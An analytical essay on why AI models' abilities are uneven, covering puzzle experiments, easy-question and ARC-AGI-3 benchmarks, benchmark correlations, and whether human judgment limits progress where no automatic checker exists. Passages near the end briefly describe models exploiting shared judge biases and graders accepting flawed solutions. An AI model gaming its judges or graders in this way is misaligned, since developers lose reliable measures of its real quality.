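An uneven profile can arise even in a model trained on a single task. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) taught a small language model the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop at the end. The model was trained only on these lines, learning to predict each next symbol.

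The model went on to solve 99.9% of new random boards. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also started playing when the board was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. The training data contained the last move of a puzzle a million times, but always at the end of a long solution. People find boards this close to the solution easiest because they need the fewest moves, whereas the model's performance depended on how closely a problem resembled its training data.

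Bhatia's model only imitated solutions, and commercial models learn from far more varied material, so the experiment illustrates one possible cause but doesn't show how much it matters in commercial models. Those models have had similar trouble, though. In early 2025, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* described several leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, failing a sliding-puzzle problem. Its author was sure that training on such tasks would fix the failures, but doubted that models could handle new kinds of reasoning if their other training hadn't prepared them for tasks this simple.

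### Easy questions and unfamiliar games

Simple errors had become rare by late 2026 but still occurred. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question several times.

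The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Random errors alone would cause some of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. Such a model may be fine for answering one question but too unreliable for a job with hundreds of steps.

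Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A program can check an answer about how many mugs are steaming, so the lack of an automatic checker does not explain these errors. But the exam can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions around one that at least one of five models had got wrong. They also chose questions for how absurd a failure would look.

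ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and is scored on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. The designers avoided language, cultural symbols and similarity to existing games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

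The gap on an earlier version of the test closed more slowly, but still within two years. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats scores below 5% as noise. The winning score in the test's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

A model can do well at unfamiliar games and still answer easy questions inconsistently. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the best model on Humanity's First Exam, but it was not fully consistent on nearly 8% of the test, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

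### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which seems hard to reconcile with an uneven profile. Epoch AI measured the correlations between the model rankings from 17 benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

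High correlations and jagged profiles are compatible, because a correlation compares models with one another, while jaggedness compares them with people. For example, four models could score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a coding test, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a visual test that every person passes. The correlation is perfect because both tests rank the models identically, but all four models do very badly on the visual test.

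In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* reports a similar figure for human test scores, where a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation between people. The paper also examines whether the common factor in models reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning material they have learned.

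Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. If a company's math score rises from 40 to 80 while its law score rises from 30 to 60, the correlation doesn't show whether the math training improved the legal work or the company bought legal training data.

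Including models released years apart also raises the correlations, Epoch AI warns, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary would rise together in a group of people aged 5 to 25, even though growing taller doesn't improve vocabulary. Krakauer's models span 2019 to 2025, so his result has the same weakness.

Separating transfer from broad training requires an experiment that changes only one kind of training. The single-subject experiments did this with small models. Math training brought modest gains in code and science but almost none on average in less closely related tasks, which looks more like the contingent world. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's general component cover subjects such as science, mathematics, code and games. None involves grading an essay or a business plan, so even a perfect correlation among them would reveal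 little about open-ended judgment.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The explanations overlap, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| No program can reward good work | Models are strong wherever a checker exists and weak wherever none does |
| Developers put their effort elsewhere | A weak ability improves once a developer works on it, and companies' models differ according to their priorities |
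| The model lacks perception, memory or context | Supplying what is missing raises performance without more training |
| Quality is hard to measure | More sensitive tests reveal progress that cruder ones miss |

### Missing checkers

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of language models, expected the model to do best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that, to do well, a model must also already know enough about the field. It calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise label for dependence on training for specific tasks.

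Several results fit this uneven profile. R1's reasoning stage improved its mathematics far more than its open-ended answers, and thinking barely improved prose in *R²-Write*. The contrast appears even within AI safety research, where Claude agents beat experienced researchers when they had a benchmark score to raise, but models did little or no better than chance at predicting experts' preferences in TASTE.

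Other cases don't fit the pattern of models doing best where software can check their work. o1-preview far outscored GPT-4 at managing medical cases, which no program can grade. The best agent fully passed fewer than a quarter of Berkeley's professional projects, even though software grades most of them. ARC-AGI-3 had exact scoring from the start, but every leading model was failing it then.

Automatic checking may still explain why the ARC gaps closed so quickly. Once a type of puzzle is public, a developer can generate millions more, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two versions before ARC-AGI-3. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how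 much practice GPT-6.2 Astra had on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

### Developers' priorities

The clearest support for the second explanation is Altman's statement that, with GPT-5.2, OpenAI put most of its effort into reasoning and coding and neglected writing. Epoch AI found statistical evidence of another company's priorities. After removing the general component, it identified a second, weaker pattern in which models were good at computer-based tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fit this pattern, which Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant, and it describes models no newer than 2025.

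The stronger evidence is that neglected abilities improved once someone worked on them. Direct training raised Qwen3-8B's writing score far more than thinking had, and expert readers began to favour GPT-4o's writing after it was fine-tuned on an author's books. Neither model had a program that could recognise good prose, so the lack of one cannot have been the only obstacle.

But developers can neglect a skill because it has no automatic checker. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that investment will go first to fields where developers can assemble the data and make a profit, and an automatic reward makes training cheaper. To separate the effect of neglect from that of the missing checker, a company could spend the same amount on two equally weak skills, one checkable and one not, and compare the gains. If priorities were the whole explanation, the gains should be similar. Effort alone is not always enough.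 Even after training with Meta's improved rubrics, a model's Wikipedia articles scored far below the human versions.

### Missing perception, memory or context

ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually clean test of the third explanation, because ARC Prize ran the same model with two kinds of memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the version that came before GPT-6.2:

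| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the standard setup. Changing the memory added 61.5 points with no reasoning, and the model's training was the same throughout. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Much of its apparent weakness in learning new games was therefore a weakness in keeping track of them. The memory change can't fully explain the rise from below 1%, because the newer models also scored far higher than that in the standard setup.

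Mistakes in perception probably explain many of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. If a model has misread a photograph, longer reasoning still starts from the wrong facts. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that need a little more interpretation. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts when asked whether two more books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps. These are published examples of failure, so they don't show how often the models get such questions right.

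Missing context also affects professional work. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the requests were shortened. Missing context explains the TASTE results less convincingly, because models and researchers read the same proposals, though the researchers also had years of experience. It also doesn't fully explain the Auden course, since Mollick had asked for something fun at the start.

### Progress that tests fail to show

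Noisy judgments can hide real improvement. If careful readers would prefer a new model's essays 70% of the time, but half of the people in a test vote at random, the new model will win only 60% of the votes. Its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 10, so the test needs about 96 votes instead of 24 to distinguish that lead from chance. Real panels can be at least this noisy, since general readers barely agreed with one another about literary quality.

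Scores from different tests also have no common unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a person who scores 6 out of 10 on a math test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. The claim that models have improved more at mathematics than at prose depends partly on how each test spaces its scores. The pass mark matters too, as the contrast between GDPval and Berkeley's projects showed.

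The difficulty of measuring prose quality is probably not the main cause of the uneven profile. Expert readers easily detected the effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o, and a model grader did the same for Qwen3-8B's writing training. The same tests would probably have detected an improvement in prose as large as the one in mathematics.

Poor measurement can also make progress look larger than it is. The model judge almost always chose the reasoning model's story, while human readers favored it far less clearly. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark of "experimental research taste", but cautions that the benchmark may mostly measure experimental design and that some answers may have leaked.

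## Whether human data still sets a ceiling where no checker exists

Models trained only to imitate people can outperform every person they learned from, at least at some tasks. Human judgment is a tighter limit than human data, because when people decide which answers earn a reward, training can't favour an improvement that none of them recognises. Real outcomes can show when the judges are wrong, but in business strategy they may take years.

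### The argument for a ceiling

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Imitating people, or earning high ratings from them, pulls a model towards human level.
2. To go further, a model needs a training signal that doesn't come from human performance or opinion.
3. Only fields with automatic checkers supply such a signal on a large scale.
4. Gains in those fields don't transfer to other work.
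5. In other work, therefore, the ceiling stays.

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that models need a signal from outside human opinion. When an expert rates a proposal before anyone has tried it, the reward reflects the expert's expectations instead of the results. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. Their example of a system without this limit is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

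But Silver and Sutton argue that domains beyond mathematics and code also offer such a signal, and they list profits, exam results, sleep and heart rate as possible rewards. A person's opinion can count too if it reports a consequence, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it, rather than an expert's prediction from the recipe.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Experiments on imitation test whether human data keeps a model near human level. Forecasting and rubric training test whether useful training signals exist outside mathematics and code, and resolved events already provide one for forecasting. The single-subject experiments and R1's reasoning stage test transfer, and they suggest that reasoning gains carry over little to open-ended work. But even without transfer, the conclusion fails if human ratings can take a model past human level or if developers can find another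 signal.

### Average people, best experts and best judges

"Human level" can mean several things. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, defines a range of standards, from beating the average person to beating whichever person is best at each question. Adding human judges gives four possible ceilings:

| Ceiling | A model passes it when |
|---|---|
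| The average person | Its work is better than a typical person's |
| The best individual | Its work is better overall than any one person's |
| The combined knowledge of all experts | It beats even the best expert on each question |
| The best human judge | Its work is better in ways that even the best judge can't recognise |

Imitation alone can make a model better than the best individual it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on game records from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated 1,000 or lower. It learned to predict the next character in each record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. It played at a rating of about 1,500 when it almost always chose the move it gave the highest probability.

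Choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the players the model learned from. Weak players often see the right move but blunder in different ways, so the blunders split the vote. If the model instead picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it reproduces the blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that picks moves this way can't beat the best player it learned from. Voting also needs variety in the data. A model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, and the researchers link this to less diverse data.

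In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the others gave many different wrong answers.

A model can also learn to answer each question like the relevant specialist if experts write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues studied questions that require one fact from each of two experts, so neither could answer alone. A model can sometimes answer these by combining the two facts, which would take it past the third ceiling.

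These methods suit open-ended work less well. Voting helps when the best answer is also the most common one, but in fiction the most common choice is often a cliché. Voting also fails when many people share a mistake. If most management books recommend the same bad policy, a model that learns from them will probably recommend it too.

A model can improve further by training on human ratings than on human examples. Cunningham describes an experiment in which developers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He attributes this to tacit knowledge, meaning that people can recognise quality they couldn't describe or produce on demand. The human writers may not have known what the raters wanted, which would have made the comparison unfair.

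A model that has passed the first three ceilings can still be limited by the fourth. On the medical management cases, o1-preview scored far above the physicians, but the rubrics covered only the points that an expert panel had thought to include.

Training can even remove a better idea if the rater doesn't recognize it. Suppose a model writes eight business plans, and a rater gives seven conventional ones 0.8 each. The eighth would earn twice as much money as the others, but the rater doesn't see why and gives it 0.4. GRPO assigns the eighth plan an advantage of −2.65, which makes the model less likely to write it again. The only wrong answer among eight attempts at a math problem would get the same advantage.

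For some tasks, the idea of surpassing the best human judge makes little sense. Cunningham points out that a sentence means what people take it to mean, so a model can't understand it better than everyone. Similarly, a joke that nobody could ever find funny isn't a good joke. But a business plan or a treatment can succeed even if every expert expected it to fail, so the fourth ceiling matters most for strategy, planning and advice.

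### The case that the ceiling will last

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce a model superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed thinks models get good only at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most jobs.

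Most writing about a job describes the work without recording how someone did it. A model can learn to predict every word of a president's biography without learning how to win an election. Code is an exception because the text online is the work itself. Reed says language models can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion without being able to win at it, because they learned to produce advice that looks good. He adds that learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

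He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Simulating a market requires knowing what customers want, but customers reveal much of that only when they choose what to buy. A company that trains models in isolation may not notice that its tests have stopped measuring the intended skill. Even in programming, Reed reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of software problems.

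Reed's point about markets is stronger than his claim about practice. R1's success at planning puzzles suggests that some skill can develop without direct practice. Developers could also have a model play millions of practice games of Dominion, because it has rules and a winner, but they have no comparable simulator for a new product. Reed doesn't think the ceiling is permanent. He expects superintelligence to arrive through slow and expensive use in the real economy, though he warns readers to expect "bombastic claims" from him.

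In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI companies' spending on training exercises contradicted predictions that AI would soon learn as people do. The companies were paying for exercises that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that a model close to human-like learning wouldn't need most of these exercises, because it could learn on the job.

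Patel illustrates this with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

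The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a developer might pay to teach a common skill once even if its model could learn it on the job. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools. But he thinks most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company, which developers can't teach in advance.

Toby Ord argues that further gains from reinforcement learning require very large increases in computing. From charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, he estimated that raising a score on AIME from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computing when the model answers, or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Patel cites his estimate that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations would need about a million times as much computing for reinforcement learning. The early increases in this training added little to total computing because it had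 used so little compared with pretraining.

Weak transfer would make this problem much worse. Suppose every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 10 points in mathematics and, through transfer, 1 point in business advice. Gaining 10 points in advice would then take ten tenfold increases, or ten billion times as much training. Ord's estimate is based on a few charts of a math test, and more efficient methods could reduce the training needed. AI has since proved major conjectures, so the need for so much training hasn't stopped progress in mathematics. But it does make training on mathematics an unattractive way to improve everything else.

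### Where judging is easier, and where it isn't

The most common reply is that judging work is often easier than producing it, a difference called the generation-verification gap. Wei notes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly check whether it works. If people or models can pick the best of many attempts, training can teach a model to reach that quality routinely, and the process can then be repeated.

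When Motwani and colleagues had Qwen models choose among their own stories, the advantage from choosing kept growing with the number of drafts, so a model can be better at judging writing than at producing it.

But a model judges less well when it couldn't have produced the improvement itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this with flawed answers that a large model tried to repair. The large model then compared two repairs of each answer by a smaller model, one made with a user's feedback and one without. It preferred the repair made with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

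The model's rate of wrong choices rose from 12.3% to 27.8% in the cases where a developer most needs a judge more capable than the writer. It still chose correctly 72% of the time, well above chance, so it often recognised improvements that it couldn't have made alone. In TASTE, models showed no comparable skill at judging research proposals.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) agrees that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, but finds that it is hard for a model to list every acceptable answer in advance. Writing a rubric is similar because the writer has to anticipate what could make a plan good.

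Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, as in the chess experiment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, reports that twelve leading models had a pervasive bias towards optimism when assessing research proposals in SoundnessBench. Averaging their scores would leave most of a shared bias in place, and a model trained on those scores would learn to write proposals that exploit it. Human experts can also share biases.

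### Better examples from longer thinking

A developer could also let a model think about a problem for an hour, then train it to give the resulting answer immediately. The trained model would reach better answers with another hour of thinking, and the developer could repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Because the model produces its own training examples, they could eventually be better than anything a person had written.

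This works only where longer thinking produces better answers. *R²-Write* found that longer thinking helped far less with prose than with mathematics, so an hour of thought about a short story might produce an example hardly better than the first draft. The method looks more promising for professional work, since o3 and GPT-5 did better on GDPval when they thought longer.

The developer also has to check that the longer answer is better. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but strategy requires a judge, and repeating the process could compound the judge's errors. For example, a model that learns to sound slightly more confident in each round, because the judge rates confident answers higher, might give much worse advice after ten rounds.

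### Learning from what happens

Real outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. Toner suggests a simple way to collect them from AI agents. After each task, the user would click to say whether it worked, and developers would train the next agent on the answers. This would suit booking a flight, because the user soon knows whether the booking is right. With a retirement plan, the user could report only a first impression, because the outcome takes years to appear.

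Some outcomes take longer to observe than any developer can wait. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that it might take 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. It also cites self-driving cars, which took decades to develop because safety and practical problems limited how fast each version could learn from the last. By contrast, the AI AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

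Running many copies at once produces more outcomes, but not sooner. If 1,000 AI managers each run a shop for a year, a developer gets 1,000 results but has had only one chance to act on them. R1-Zero's training included thousands of such chances. Developers can train repeatedly on the same results, but they can't see how a revised strategy works until someone tries it.

Luck makes outcomes harder to learn from. Suppose one strategy gives new shops a 50% chance of surviving and a better strategy gives them 55%. About 765 shops would have to try each strategy before the expected difference reached the 95% margin of error. Nobody will have that many comparable cases for a decision that a company makes once in ten years.

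Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. A reader of his essay replied that a large group of AI agents could notice a missing skill, collect data on it and build its own training exercises. Such a group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because so many copies would be collecting it. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send each copy into a different war.

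Companies may also refuse to share their results because the data could help competitors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that AI companies could pay for the data or train a separate model for each customer. Such deals can still fail even when everyone would gain from them. In the essay's example, three sandwich suppliers earn $1 each a year, and their industry would earn $9 if all three sold their data. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, and the third supplier would collect $4 of it because the others needed what it had, so each supplier has a reason to hold out.

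### A slowdown instead of a stop

In an essay, Forethought asks whether data shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and thereby accelerate progress. It accepts that there is a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best training data that developers can easily get from experts or existing human work. Developers are already close to it in some fields. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

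Above this level, developers can't collect better examples from people and have to create them, which takes more thinking and computing. But experts can already set and check problems they couldn't solve themselves, and a model's solutions to those problems are better than any human example. Forethought concludes that progress will slow above the ceiling but won't stop.

Forethought also expects the handicap to be about the same at every later stage. Suppose that without the handicap, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

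This reasoning is more convincing for AI research than for open-ended judgment. Researchers can test a new training method by running it, however advanced it is. Strategies may become harder to judge as they improve, because people will understand less of why they should work. Each step would then be harder than the last, which could cancel the acceleration.

Forethought's second argument is that learning algorithms generalise far better than the networks they train. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm trained networks to play both. The Transformer was designed to process text but also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people use it for string theory. AI researchers could therefore develop a much more efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it to other work.

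Models could become much more efficient learners, since language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If they learned as efficiently as people, data would be much less of a problem. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

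If this happens, Patel's objection largely disappears, because nobody would have to build separate exercises for every small task. But AlphaZero could learn Go because the rules determine who wins. Without such a check, an efficient learner could acquire an expert's taste from a few hundred examples, as an apprentice does, and still have no way of knowing where the expert is wrong. Efficient learning means fewer examples are needed to match the best judges, but surpassing them still requires outcomes or some other independent signal.

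Reed also questions whether isolated AI researchers could tell which learning algorithm is best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that they could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game, with a few real-world tasks as a further check. Those tests would be good evidence about how fast an algorithm learns from clear feedback, but weaker evidence about learning from the vague, delayed feedback that a chief executive gets.

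### What weak, partial or strong transfer would mean for forecasts

If transfer is weak, superhuman ability should arrive one field at a time, in an order that depends on which fields have good feedback. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay even the automation of AI research, because developers have plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, and might have to build exercises for most parts of a researcher's job. Reed also concludes that organisations with records of real work would have more power than they realise, and that AI companies might enter other industries themselves to get the data.

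Partial transfer is closest to Toner's guess about modest sets of examples, by which she means possibly hundreds or thousands per field. That could make models as good as experts in many fields fairly quickly, but it wouldn't by itself make them better than the experts who chose the examples. Forecasts of expert-level and superhuman advice should therefore be further apart than the same forecasts for mathematics.

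If transfer is strong, training on mathematics and code might also make models better judges, which would give developers a training signal for tasks that no program can check. A short gap between superhuman mathematics and superhuman strategy is most plausible in this case.

Transformer describes one side in the disagreement as expecting AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, and the other as expecting that to take five years, 20 years or longer. Both sides mostly agree that some experiments will take time however capable the AI is. A model that was a superhuman strategist would also be hard to identify at first, because its best plans might look like mistakes to the people judging them.
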